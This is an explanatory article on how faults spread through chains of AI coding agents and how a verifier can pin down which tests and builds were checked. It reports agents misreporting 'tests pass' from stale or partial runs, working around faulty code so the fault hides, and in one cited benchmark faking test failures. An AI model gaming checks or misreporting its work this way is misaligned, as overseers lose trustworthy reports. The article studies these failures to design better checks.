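A more careful agent B would run a whole purchase against the bank's test server and notice the $2,000 charge. Ideally, it would then report that task A is faulty. But its assignment is to get the checkout working, and the quickest way to do that is to pass 20. It might also add a test that requires the checkout to pass 20. Every test of the checkout would then succeed, including the whole purchase, and the fault in task A would be harder to find.

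What a customer pays for a 20-dollar purchase then depends on both tasks:

| What agent B did | While the function takes dollars | After someone repairs the function |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the documentation and passes 2000 | 2,000 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Adapted to the function and passes 20 | 20 dollars | 20 cents |

Repairing task A also repairs the checkout if agent B followed the documentation, but if agent B adapted its code to the faulty function, the repair breaks a checkout that seemed to work. The purchase test then starts failing right after someone changes the payment function, so the next agent may well blame the repair and undo it.

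Agent C faces the same choice and may make it differently, in which case the checkout would pass dollars and the refund job would pass cents. Whoever finds the fault has to redo task A, then check tasks B and C and their tests for parts that assumed dollars.

Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, distinguishes exposure to a fault from incorporation of it. An agent is exposed when it works with the faulty code, and it incorporates the fault when its own code becomes wrong as a result and stays wrong after someone repairs the original.

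In Russo's hypothetical example, one agent rewrites a function that decides which days belong to a billing period and mistakenly leaves out the last day. A second agent is adding a function that calculates the length of the period, and its test compares the two functions. The test fails, and the second agent makes it pass by leaving out the last day in its own function too. Undoing the first agent's change would not fix the second function, which would still count 30 days in March.

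### The arithmetic of a chain

If a project has five tasks and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the probability that all five are right is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Now add a gate after each task that catches 80% of faults, and assume that the agent repairs every fault the gate catches. The chance that a task stays faulty falls from 10% to 2%, which gives

$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.2)^5 = 0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

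The result depends on repair as well as detection. In Luo and colleagues' study, the agents' own checks led to the repair of only about 30% of wrong solutions. At that rate, the figure would be 0.70.

A single check at the end would also give 0.90 if it caught 80% of the faults in all five tasks and agents repaired them, so the calculation doesn't show that checks need to come early. The case for checking at each handoff is that later agents reuse earlier output, which the calculation leaves out. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, gives the same formula for a chain of agents but, for this reason, considers it useful only as intuition.

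A fault does more damage when later tasks reuse the faulty work. Suppose the five tasks form a single chain, and an agent that starts from correct work succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that all five tasks are right is 0.59 whether or not faults spread, because no agent receives faulty work when every task is right. But when at least one task goes wrong, an average of 1.2 tasks are faulty if faults are independent, compared with 3.2 if every fault spreads to all later tasks.

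Reuse can also make faults harder to find. For example, agent B may write a workaround that hides agent A's mistake. If such workarounds cut the final check's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the chance of a fully correct project would fall from 0.90 to 0.77. A gate on task A runs before any workaround exists to hide the mistake.

A fault can also spread between changes that several agents have open at the same time. Russo models this like an epidemic. Let $R$ be the average number of other changes that each faulty change passes its fault to. If $R$ is below 1, a single fault ends up in about $1/(1-R)$ changes, which is two when $R$ is 0.5 and ten when $R$ is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, the spread can sustain itself.

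Russo applied the model to 33,105 pull requests written by agents, linking any two that were open at the same time and edited the same file. Thirteen repositories held 42.5% of these pull requests, and in each of those repositories $R$ would exceed 1 if a fault crossed one link in twenty. Faults therefore have many routes to spread along, but Russo did not measure how often they spread.

### Chains of real bug fixes

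*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of inherited faults on real code, using 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains were three bugs long, and agents fixed the bugs in order. In one condition, the agent started from the developers' correct fixes for the earlier bugs. In the other, it built on whatever fixes agents had already made, right or wrong, much as it would under an orchestrator with no gate.

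Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context, the share of bugs fixed was 58.9% on top of correct fixes and 36.5% on top of the agents' own. GPT-5.5's results show how the gap grows along the chain:

| Position in the chain | Fixed, on top of correct fixes | Fixed, on top of agents' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

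The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5 did better on them when the earlier fixes were correct.

Jin and colleagues attributed a failure to inherited code when an agent could not fix a later bug on top of agents' earlier work but did fix it from a correct starting point. These cases made up 318 of 663 failures, or 48%. Usually an earlier fix was incomplete. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the correct fix for an earlier bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test then failed even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug.

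The 48% figure is rough because an agent can, by chance, fix a bug in one run and miss it in another. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that some tests require details that are missing from the bug reports.

The results for whole chains suggest that most of the damage occurs after a failed fix. The share of chains in which every fix was right fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. When agents worked on top of agents' fixes, they fixed about 22% of third bugs, so roughly three-quarters of those successes came in chains with no earlier failure. Agents rarely did well after inheriting a failed fix, but when they inherited good ones they seem to have done almost as well as with developers' fixes. A gate that held back each fix until the previous one was right would therefore probably prevent much of the loss, although Jin and colleagues did not test one.

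Tests run between tasks would miss some inherited faults. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent's change to parse_crontab, a program that reads schedules. The change passed the tests for its own task and for the next one. Later, an agent was asked to make the program accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, and 8 of 10 tests failed because of undefined names in code unrelated to that task. The agent completed the same task when it started from the human developer's version of the code.

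*SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that one early mistake can cause test failures across dozens of later milestones, and that faulty code often stops later tests from running at all. When a test can't run, it produces no evidence about whether the code it covers is correct.

### Checking at each handoff or only at the end

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) compared checks at different points in a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent takes figures from company filings, an analyst calculates with them, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

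Singh and Pawar inserted 346 errors into the researcher's output across 140 questions, typically by changing a dollar amount by 15% to 40%. In their example, the error changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from the true $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

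| Where the check ran | Errors that survived | Reports with no surviving error |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At each handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check runs matters more than whether it runs. Their comparison can't establish this, because the checks also differed in what they could do. A check at a handoff gave the next agent the correct figure. The final check could flag an error, but no agent remained to correct it, so that check had almost no way to improve the report. A fairer comparison would let the final check send the report back for repair.

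In another experiment, Singh and Pawar separated the effect of a check's timing from the effect of repair by running the same detectors on each agent's output in turn. GPT-4o, which did not have the right answers, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program that compared the figures with reference data found 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively. The errors became harder to find, but the program still found most of them at the end. The gap between 58.4% and 16.2% would therefore probably have been much smaller if the final check had been able to trigger corrections.

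The handoff checks also show why it is risky to combine catch rates as if the checks were independent. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught 89%. They actually caught 76.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first check alone. A pipeline with several gates that run similar tests could have the same weakness.

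In about a third of the cases where a check at a handoff caught an error, the next agent dropped the false figure but did not replace it with the correct one. The checks also had reference values to compare with, which a pipeline doing new work would often lack.

### Whether code is different

An old fault should be easier to find in code than in a financial report. The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline could not see the filings, but agent B can open the payment function, and the orchestrator can rerun task A's tests at any time. A test that sends 2000 to the function and expects a 20-dollar charge will fail even after agent B has worked around the fault. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe software as something of an exception among uses for agents, because programs can check the output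 and errors surface quickly.

Elina tested Maat, a program that checks each handoff against fixed rules and can stop the work. In a workflow where 12 agents took software from specification to release, the checks raised the score by only 0.8%, compared with 7.7% to 29.1% in five other kinds of work, such as insurance claims. Elina attributes the small gain to the software agents having repeated access to the original specification and often working out the requirements again for themselves.

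The 0.8% figure excludes runs that Maat stopped without a confirmed fault. If those runs count as failures, the checks lowered the software score by 23.1%. Across all six workflows, 35 of the 94 stops were false alarms, mostly because of defects in Maat. The software comparison includes only 19 pairs of runs, and every agent used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact percentages may differ in other pipelines. The results still show that a badly configured gate can do more harm than good.

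Access to the source helps only if agents use it. The agents in Jin and colleagues' study could read and run all the code they inherited, but they still failed far more often when building on agents' fixes. When a late test finds the fault in the payment function, the shop must also repair whatever agents B and C built around it.

### How often later agents catch a fault

Without a gate, an orchestrator relies on later agents to notice earlier mistakes. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this by passing multiple-choice questions through three models in sequence: a planner, an executor and a critic. Depending on the model and role, the executor or critic corrected a wrong answer in 1.3% to 10.0% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 0.25% to 1.9%. Most failures that remained at the end began with the planner.

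Those rates come from pipelines with defined roles and a consistent format for handoffs. With simpler handoffs, later agents could make the results much less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly by itself, but when its answers went through Claude Sonnet and then GPT-4o, only 71.7% of the final answers were correct. With structured handoffs, the same three models returned to 99.2%. Depending on the combination of models, structured handoffs improved accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on the programming questions, but by no more than 4 points on a set of logic questions.

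Barrak's results are better evidence for clear handoffs than for gates, because none of the pipelines held back an answer until it passed a check. The answers were also single letters, which are much simpler than code.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, estimated how often poor checking is to blame when agents work together. They developed MAST, a taxonomy of failures, and used it to classify more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs. Verification problems made up 23.5% of the failures:

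| Verification problem | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The run ended too early | 6.2% |
| The check was missing or incomplete | 8.2% |
| The check gave the wrong result | 9.1% |

The other failures came from the system's design or poor coordination between agents. Better checks could probably catch more than 23.5% of failures, because they can also catch faults that began with a misread instruction or a lost message. Cemri and colleagues found that low-level checks at the end of a run, such as whether the code compiles, were not enough. In one experiment, adding a check against the overall goal improved task success by 15.6%.

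Most of those runs used models from the GPT-4o generation, but faulty checks are still associated with failure in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents wrongly approved faulty output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Error messages are a poor substitute for checking, because *MAESTRO* (2026) finds that about 75% of failures in multi-agent systems produce no explicit error.

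### Teams that check less than a single agent

Dividing a job among agents can itself reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

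With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, so they found the missed cases less often. When they did find them, they were less likely to attempt a fix. In a statistical analysis covering all five models, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. In a second job, building a news recommender, they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Less checking may explain the gap in some kinds of work but not in others.

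Srinivasan and colleagues also tried keeping each coder's task open until a reviewer agent approved the work. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the job, and a coder acting as safety lead had authority to change any file.

These jobs measured how agents trade safety against cost, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary bugs. But a gate on each task can leave a similar gap in the shop. Agent A tests the payment function, agent B tests the checkout with a mock, and both tasks pass. Neither agent has run a purchase through both parts, and that test won't happen before task D unless it is required to complete task B.

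## Identifying exactly which tests ran

An orchestrator can require a purchase test before it marks task B complete, but this helps only if the orchestrator can tell whether that test ran. A report of "tests pass" can be true even if the purchase test never ran.

In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, the developer Holloran (2026) gives several examples from five months of running coding agents. In one, two agents each reorganized a CI configuration file on the same day and reported that the tests passed. CI rejected both changes within minutes because renaming a job broke tests that check the job names in that file. One agent admitted that it had read only the end of the test output.

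More often, Holloran's agents ran the wrong checks in good faith. In one batch, two of seven pull requests failed because the agents had run `lint`, while CI ran `lint:ci`, which also checks for duplicated code. In another project, CI checked data types throughout the code and the agent did not. A third fault appeared only in the production build.

Some of the contradictions had causes other than the choice of tests. All 3,933 tests passed on one machine, but one of them failed in CI, which ran the code on a newer version of Node. A security check passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 on the same commit, because a warning about a dependency had come out in between.

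Holloran now has agents run exactly the commands that CI runs and paste the test runner's summary line, such as "Tests 3933 passed (3933)". He can compare that line with the CI log in seconds. His account covers one developer's projects and gives no overall error rate, but the rule takes almost no effort to follow and prevents careless summaries. The summary line still doesn't identify which tests ran, so it would stay the same if an agent deleted the purchase test and added a trivial one.

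### What identifies a test

Two files can each contain a test called `test_charge`, so a display name alone is not enough to identify a test. *Failure fingerprints* (Scholten, 2026) describes how Depot, a CI provider, recognizes the same test across runs by combining the suite, file, class and test names.

How precisely a test should be identified depends on the purpose. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) counts how often agents repeat a test, so it treats three different commands that all run `test_bar` as the same test. That works for counting repetition, but a gate that used these short names could confuse files in different folders.

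Many tests also have parameters, meaning the runner calls one test function with several inputs and counts each as a separate test. In pytest, a Python test runner, these might appear as `test_charge[2000]` and `test_charge[1999]`. If the required-test list names only `test_charge`, an agent can remove one of the inputs and the list will still seem complete. Pytest numbers complex inputs by default, so inserting a new one at the start can shift every later name to a different input. Recording the input itself is therefore safer.

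Depot's four names are enough to follow a test's history, but a gate also needs a record of what the test checks. Suppose agent A changes the expected charge for 2000 from 20 dollars to 2,000 dollars. The test keeps its name and parameters but now passes on the faulty function. A hash of the test's code would reveal the edit.

The hash should also cover the test's fixtures, which are the data and setup code it relies on. If a fixture connects to the bank's test server and agent A replaces it with a mock that always returns 20 dollars, the test can pass even though its own code hasn't changed.

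| Change | Compared by name only | Compared by name, parameters and hash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes the expected amount | Same test | Altered |
| Agent replaces the bank server with a mock | Same test | Altered |
| Agent removes one input | Same test, if the list names only the function | Missing |
| Agent moves or renames the test | Missing | Missing, but the hash can help find it |

The last row is often a false alarm. Scholten warns that a change to one piece of metadata can make an old test look new. A verifier can search for a test with the same hash under another name and suggest it as a match, but someone other than agent A should approve the change to the list.

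Deciding how much code the hash should cover is hard because tests call helper functions, which call others. Hashing the entire test folder catches almost any edit, but it also raises an alarm when an agent adds a harmless test. Hashing only the test function misses changes to its helpers. A reasonable compromise is to hash each test file together with the shared fixtures and the runner's settings.

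### Where a test can drop out

A test can drop out at discovery, when the runner looks for tests. According to pytest's *Good Integration Practices*, pytest searches for files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`. If agent A moved the payment tests to `payment_checks.py` while tidying up, pytest would no longer find them automatically. Agent A could also cause this without touching a test, by changing the settings that control which folders and file names count, which are described in pytest's *Changing standard (Python) test discovery*.

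When pytest finds no tests, it exits with code 5. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven codes. The last column below shows what would happen if a TaskCompleted hook in Claude Code ran pytest and returned its code unchanged.

| Code | Meaning in pytest | Effect on task A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All collected tests passed | Completes |
| 1 | Some tests failed | Completes |
| 2 | The user interrupted the run | Stays open |
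| 3 | Internal error | Completes |
| 4 | Wrong use of the command line | Completes |
| 5 | No tests collected | Completes |
| 6 | Too many warnings | Completes |

A script like Anthropic's sample, which blocks on any exit code other than 0, would avoid most of these errors. It would still miss cases where only some tests are lost, since pytest returns 0 if it finds four of five tests and all four pass. A plugin mentioned in pytest's documentation can also change the exit code for a run with no tests.

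An exit code can reliably show whether a chosen set of tests passed, but something else has to establish that those were the right tests. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a program for building coding benchmarks, found that judging test outcomes by exit code agreed with manual inspection in every case.

A test command may select only some of the tests. In an example from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex ran one test class and saw one failure. It found two more failures in another package only when it later ran the full suite.

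Running the full test suite can also miss failures, because the suite may not include a required test. In about half of the false reports of success sampled in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the last passing run was of the repository's own suite, and only the benchmark's hidden tests exposed the failures.

Some tests skip themselves under certain conditions, for example when a server is unreachable. pytest returns 0 if it skips some tests and the rest pass. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, counts a test file as passing only if at least one test passes and none fails, so a file with only skipped tests doesn't qualify. A file with one passing test and nine skipped ones would still pass, so a gate should count individual tests instead of files.

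A test may also fail to run because the test process crashes, times out or never starts properly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* describes an agent that tried eight times to run a set of Django tests with a command that could not find the right module. All 31 tests ran and passed with the project's own test script. Holloran's agents also lost time on fresh copies of a project that needed a setup command before any test would work.

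Finally, a test failure can get lost in reporting because agents often shorten long output to save space and may cut the part that shows it. Even when the failure is visible, the agent may submit the work anyway. In at least 43 of 300 failed requests that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* sampled, the agent's output had named a failing test that also failed later under the hidden grader. A verifier should therefore read each test's result directly from the runner, not from the agent's summary.

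### Comparing required tests with passed tests

To catch losses at any of these stages, the verifier can compare sets of tests:

1. Before judging the work, fix the required-test list $R$, with each test's name, parameters and hash.
2. Have the runner list the tests it finds in the finished work, and compute their hashes. These tests form the discovered set $D$.
3. Run the required tests and record a result for each one. Tests that ran to a result form $E$, and those that passed form $P$. A skipped test belongs to neither set.
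4. Pass the work only if every required test is in $P$:

$$R \subseteq P$$

A test's identity includes its hash, so an edited test does not count as the required one. When the condition fails, the other sets show where each missing test was dropped.

| Required tests in this set | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| $R \setminus D$ | The runner did not find them, or found altered versions |
| $(R \cap D) \setminus E$ | The runner found them, but they did not run to a result |
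| $(R \cap E) \setminus P$ | They ran and failed |

Suppose task A has five required tests. Only one needs the bank's test server, and that test skips itself if the server is unreachable. Agent A's machine cannot reach the server.

| Required test | Discovered | Executed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 charges 20 dollars at the bank's test server | Yes | No | No |
| A negative amount causes an error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
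| A missing card number causes an error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A declined card causes an error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A repeated request charges the customer only once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The runner exits with code 0 and prints "4 passed, 1 skipped". Agent A reports "done, tests pass", which is true of every test that ran. But those four tests would pass even if the function still took dollars instead of cents. Comparing $R$ with $P$ shows that the charge test is in $R$ but not in $P$, so tasks B and C stay blocked.

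If agent A had deleted the charge test, the runner would have found four tests, and all four would have passed. Comparing the executed tests with the discovered tests would not reveal the deletion. Detecting it requires a list of tests made before agent A finished.

Agent A may still add its own tests, but they are not in $R$, so they can't replace a missing required test. The project's developers have to decide whether a failure in these extra tests should also block the task.

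A test that never ran leaves the quality of the code unknown, so the verifier might report the result as unresolved rather than failed. Either result blocks the next task, but agent A should not have to repair code when the grader is at fault. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found three tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench that all eight agents failed because of grader errors. For two of them, the grader could not set up or collect the tests. For the third, every test passed, but the grader still marked the task unresolved. The benchmark's maintainers confirmed all three errors.

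### A grader that restores its own tests

A verifier can also prevent changes to the tests by supplying its own copies. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) does this for 110 programming tasks from nine games built with Unreal Engine 5. After the agent finishes, the grader starts a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files. It replaces any test folder the agent left with the hidden tests, adds its own fixtures and compiles everything together.

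The grader then runs the game and collects a result for each test. It fails the submission if any test fails, if it finds no tests, or if the number of completed tests differs from the number discovered. A crash, a failed build or a timeout also counts as a failure. When La and colleagues graded all 1,210 submissions again, no verdict changed, although 10 of 11,307 individual test results did.

Restoring the tests is simpler than investigating each edit, and it makes deletions harmless. The rule about counts then catches tests that the grader discovered but did not complete, but not tests missing from both counts. Three of the benchmark's 1,114 tests are disabled and never run, yet the reference solution for that task still passes. Comparing the tests that ran with a list of all 1,114 would have shown that three were missing.

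An ordinary pipeline can restore required tests in the same way if those tests exist before the agent starts. It should have a separate folder for any useful tests the agent wrote, so that restoring the required tests doesn't overwrite them.

### Why a new test should fail on the old code

A new test that passes is evidence that a change works only if the test would have failed without that change. The verifier can check this by running the test on the old code first.

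In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this method to build a benchmark from real repairs to 12 Python projects. They ran the tests that developers had added with each repair, once before applying the fix and once after. They kept a task only if at least one test changed from failing to passing. About 90,000 pull requests yielded 2,294 tasks.

The two runs sort the tests into four groups. In the shop, they could look like this:

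| Old code | New code | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Fail-to-pass | 2000 charges 20 dollars |
| Pass | Pass | Pass-to-pass | A declined card causes an error |
| Pass | Fail | Pass-to-fail | 20 charges 20 dollars |
| Fail | Fail | Fail-to-fail | A receipt test that was already broken |

To solve a SWE-bench task, an agent's code must pass every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues count a missing test as a failure. The typical task has one fail-to-pass test, which checks the repair, and 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), researchers have since built versions of the benchmark for other programming languages and longer tasks.

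Jimenez and colleagues could use the developers' fix to sort the tests, but a pipeline doing new work has no correct solution to run. It can still run the required tests on the old code before task A starts. The charge test should fail and the other four should pass. Any other result means someone should correct the list before the pipeline uses it to judge agent A's work.

Tests that agents write need the same check. *SWE Atlas* (2026) had agents write tests, then ran those tests on deliberately broken code. In one case, the broken version of a mail-handling function only returned 0. GPT-5.4 had tested only messages the program had already seen, for which 0 is the correct answer, so all three of its assertions passed. A test like this would probably also pass on code from before the feature existed.

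A test must fail on the old code for the right reason. Suppose agent A renames the payment function `charge_cents`. Any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test never checks the amount. *SWE-Factory* calls such cases "error2pass" and considers them unsuitable for benchmarks. Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks with such errors, mainly because an agent could not be expected to guess the new names. The shop's developers could add a `charge_cents` function that still takes dollars to the old code and run the test on that, so that the test could fail only because of the amount.

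La and colleagues similarly require their unfinished starting code to fail because of the missing behavior. Failures from a broken fixture or a configuration error do not count.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, add a requirement for work that is only partly done. They build long terminal tasks out of segments, each with at least one key step that an agent can discover only by running commands. Let $e_{s-1}$ be the state of the system before segment $s$, $e_s$ the state after a correct solution, and $\tilde{e}_s$ the state after the same solution without its key step. $V_s$ equals 1 if all the segment's checks pass and 0 otherwise. The checks should satisfy:

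$$V_s(e_{s-1}) = 0, \qquad V_s(\tilde{e}_s) = 0, \qquad V_s(e_s) = 1$$

The middle condition would be useful for task A. If agent A renamed the parameter but left out the key step, so the function still took dollars, a test that checked only for the new name would fail on the old code and pass on the botched version, while the charge test would fail on both.

Huang and colleagues enforce only the last condition when they accept a task. They use the other two to guide the agent that writes the checks, and measure afterwards how often those two hold. A gate could enforce all three for an important test, but someone would have to write the botched version.

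An agent that needs a test to fail on old code may also fake the failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* used GPT-5.6 to repair test environments for its benchmark, and accepted a repair only if the developers' code passed. The researchers later found and discarded 32 suspicious environments. In some, added code had changed a passing result on the old version to "failed". The researchers then moved the grader into a separate container and had it collect the results directly from the running tests.

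### Which older tests to require

The list of required tests should also include tests that cover the work of earlier tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same project, each in a new conversation. In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the new feature passed all its tests and only older behavior broke. Most first failures that broke older behavior affected something an earlier request in the chain had added or changed.

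In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three functions for defining commands in Cleo, a library for command-line programs. Each function could create a command by itself. The next request was for a way to combine them. The agent, working in a new conversation, saw that the functions were only one commit old and decided it had no earlier behavior to preserve. It rewrote them, and 41 visible tests and the hidden test for the new request passed. Two hidden tests from the previous request failed because two of the functions no longer worked alone.

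*FeatureArc* found much less of this. When every stage had passed its own tests for new behavior, only 7.3% of runs failed the final tests for new behavior across the whole feature. But its agents kept the same conversation throughout, and its chains averaged 3.6 stages instead of 20. A pipeline that gives each task to a new agent is more like the BOBA chains, so in the shop, the charge test should stay in the project after task A and join the required-test lists for tasks B, C and D.

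The run on the old code also shows whether a failure is new. In FeatureArc, agents ended 367 stages with a failing test and dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of them. They had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. If the verifier keeps the results of its own run on the old code, it doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation.

Outdated tests cause the opposite problem. In another BOBA chain, Claude Fable 5 had to add one function to lkml, a Python project. It noticed two failing tests, which still required a colon deliberately removed under earlier requests. The agent confirmed that the tests had failed before its change, then put the colon back, which undid work from two earlier requests, and reported "All 87 tests pass".

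The shop has an outdated test of this kind, which sends 20 and expects a charge of 20 dollars. It passed before task A and should fail afterwards. Whoever writes the list for task A must remove that test from the project or update it in the same change. Otherwise, a later agent could make it pass by switching the payment function back to dollars.

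## Identifying exactly which build was tested

The required-test list specifies which tests agent A's work must pass, but not which version of the code was tested. If agent A edits the payment function after the run, the orchestrator's stale verdict applies only to the earlier code and may be false for the code that agents B and C receive.

### Four ways to test the wrong code

Stale test runs, where the code was edited after the tests last ran, seem to be the most common reason for false reports of passing tests. *Tests bestanden?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two counts. One team compared about 350 such reports from 150 of its own Claude Code sessions with the session logs. It found no matching test run for 80 of them, and of the 36 it then examined closely, 32 relied on stale runs. A developer checked 101 reports from his own sessions and found 35 false, 34 of them because the run was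 stale. Each count covers a single team or developer, and AI subagents classified the developer's reports. Logs also don't show whether a test checked too little, so the counts don't establish that stale runs do more harm than narrow tests.

An agent's tests may also rely on files that it never commits. The tests run in the agent's working directory, but Git builds a commit from the staging area, which holds the file versions chosen for the next commit. If agent A puts the currency conversion in a new file and forgets to stage it, the tests pass there, but the commit lacks the file and agent B receives a payment function that can't run.

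Builds from identical source code can differ if their dependencies or tools differ. For example, a newer version of Node made one of Holloran's tests fail in CI.

Finally, someone may rebuild the package after testing it. In a scenario from Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced DevOps Engineer*, a team tests one build in a staging environment and makes a second build for production. A new version of an indirect dependency comes out between the two builds, so customers get a combination of versions that the team never tested.

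### Commit hash, source-tree hash and file digest

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same digest. A program can therefore tell whether two copies of a large project are identical by comparing their digests.

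Git hashes each file, then each folder. A folder's entry, called a tree, lists the name, mode and hash of everything in it, so the hash of the top folder, the source-tree hash, covers every file in the project. jvns.ca's *Git's Core Data Model* explains that a commit contains that tree along with its parent commits, a message, the author and committer, and the times. The commit hash therefore changes when a developer rewords the message, even if no file changes.

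Neither hash covers the program that comes out of the build. For that, the verifier has to hash the finished file itself.

| What happens | Commit hash | Source-tree hash | Digest of the built file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewords the commit message | Changes | Same | Usually the same |
| Someone edits a comment in the code | Changes | Changes | Often the same |
| Someone changes what the function does | Changes | Changes | Changes |
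| Someone installs a different compiler | Same | Same | Usually changes |

The table assumes that building the same thing twice gives the same file, which is often untrue. A commit hash is convenient for finding a version, but it doesn't uniquely identify the source code or the build, because different commits can contain the same code and one commit can produce different builds.

### Constructing a build fingerprint

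A build fingerprint combines the source-tree hash with hashes of everything else that determines the build. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, the relevant parts of a build environment usually include the dependencies and their versions, the configuration flags, and any environment variables that the build uses. For the shop, five parts should be enough:

| Part | What the verifier hashes | What it catches |
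|---|---|---|
| Source tree | All files in the commit | Agent A edits the function after the test run |
| Dependency lock file | The exact version of each outside package | The bank's client library has a new release |
| Toolchain | The compiler or interpreter, and the test runner | CI runs a newer version of Node |
| Build settings | Flags and environment variables | The tested build has a debugging option switched on |
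| Environment image | The container image, with its operating system and libraries | A system library has changed |

The verifier joins the five hashes and hashes the result:

$$F = H(h_{\text{source}} \,\|\, h_{\text{lock}} \,\|\, h_{\text{tools}} \,\|\, h_{\text{settings}} \,\|\, h_{\text{image}})$$

A verdict on one build applies to another only if both have the same $F$. The verifier should also keep the five separate hashes, because $F$ alone doesn't show which part changed. The lock file is normally in the source tree already, but hashing it separately makes dependency changes easy to spot.

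Each part has to describe what the build actually used. A lock file lists the packages the project should have, but the machine may have others. For Firefox, Mozilla uses a script that compares the packaged dependencies with recorded SHA-256 values. Its tests, on Searchfox, check that it reports any listed package that is absent, incomplete or corrupt. The script must also fail if the list is missing, since otherwise a step that never ran would appear to have produced a complete set of packages.

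Container image names cause a similar problem. Attested Delivery warns that someone can move a tag such as `myservice:v1.4.2` to a different image. A digest always refers to the same bytes, so the fingerprint should contain the image's digest instead of its tag.

To catch uncommitted files, the verifier should check out the commit into an empty directory, compute the fingerprint there and run the tests on that copy. If agent A did not commit a file, the tests fail for the same reason agent B's code would.

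Some results depend on information outside the build, such as the public vulnerability warnings used in Holloran's security check. A new warning can make a verdict out of date even when the build's fingerprint still matches, so verdicts from such checks also need an expiry time.

### Agent A edits one line after the tests

Suppose the bank's server expects an amount in dollars, so the new payment function divides the cents by 100 before sending them. Agent A commits this version, and all five required tests pass. While tidying up, Agent A mistakes the division for leftover old code and deletes it. It then commits again and reports "done, tests pass".

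The orchestrator now has a verdict on the first commit and a handoff of the second. The comparison below uses invented, shortened hashes.

| Field | Tested build | Build handed over | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tree | 91d3 | e5f8 | Yes |
| Dependency lock file | 2a60 | 2a60 | No |
| Toolchain | b714 | b714 | No |
| Build settings | 08cc | 08cc | No |
| Environment image | d92e | d92e | No |
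| Build fingerprint | 7f19 | 03bc | Yes |

The orchestrator looks for a passing verdict on build 03bc and finds only one on 7f19, so task B stays blocked. The block means that the new build has no verdict yet, not that it is faulty. The verifier reruns the five tests on 03bc, and the charge test fails because an amount of 2000 now charges 2,000 dollars.

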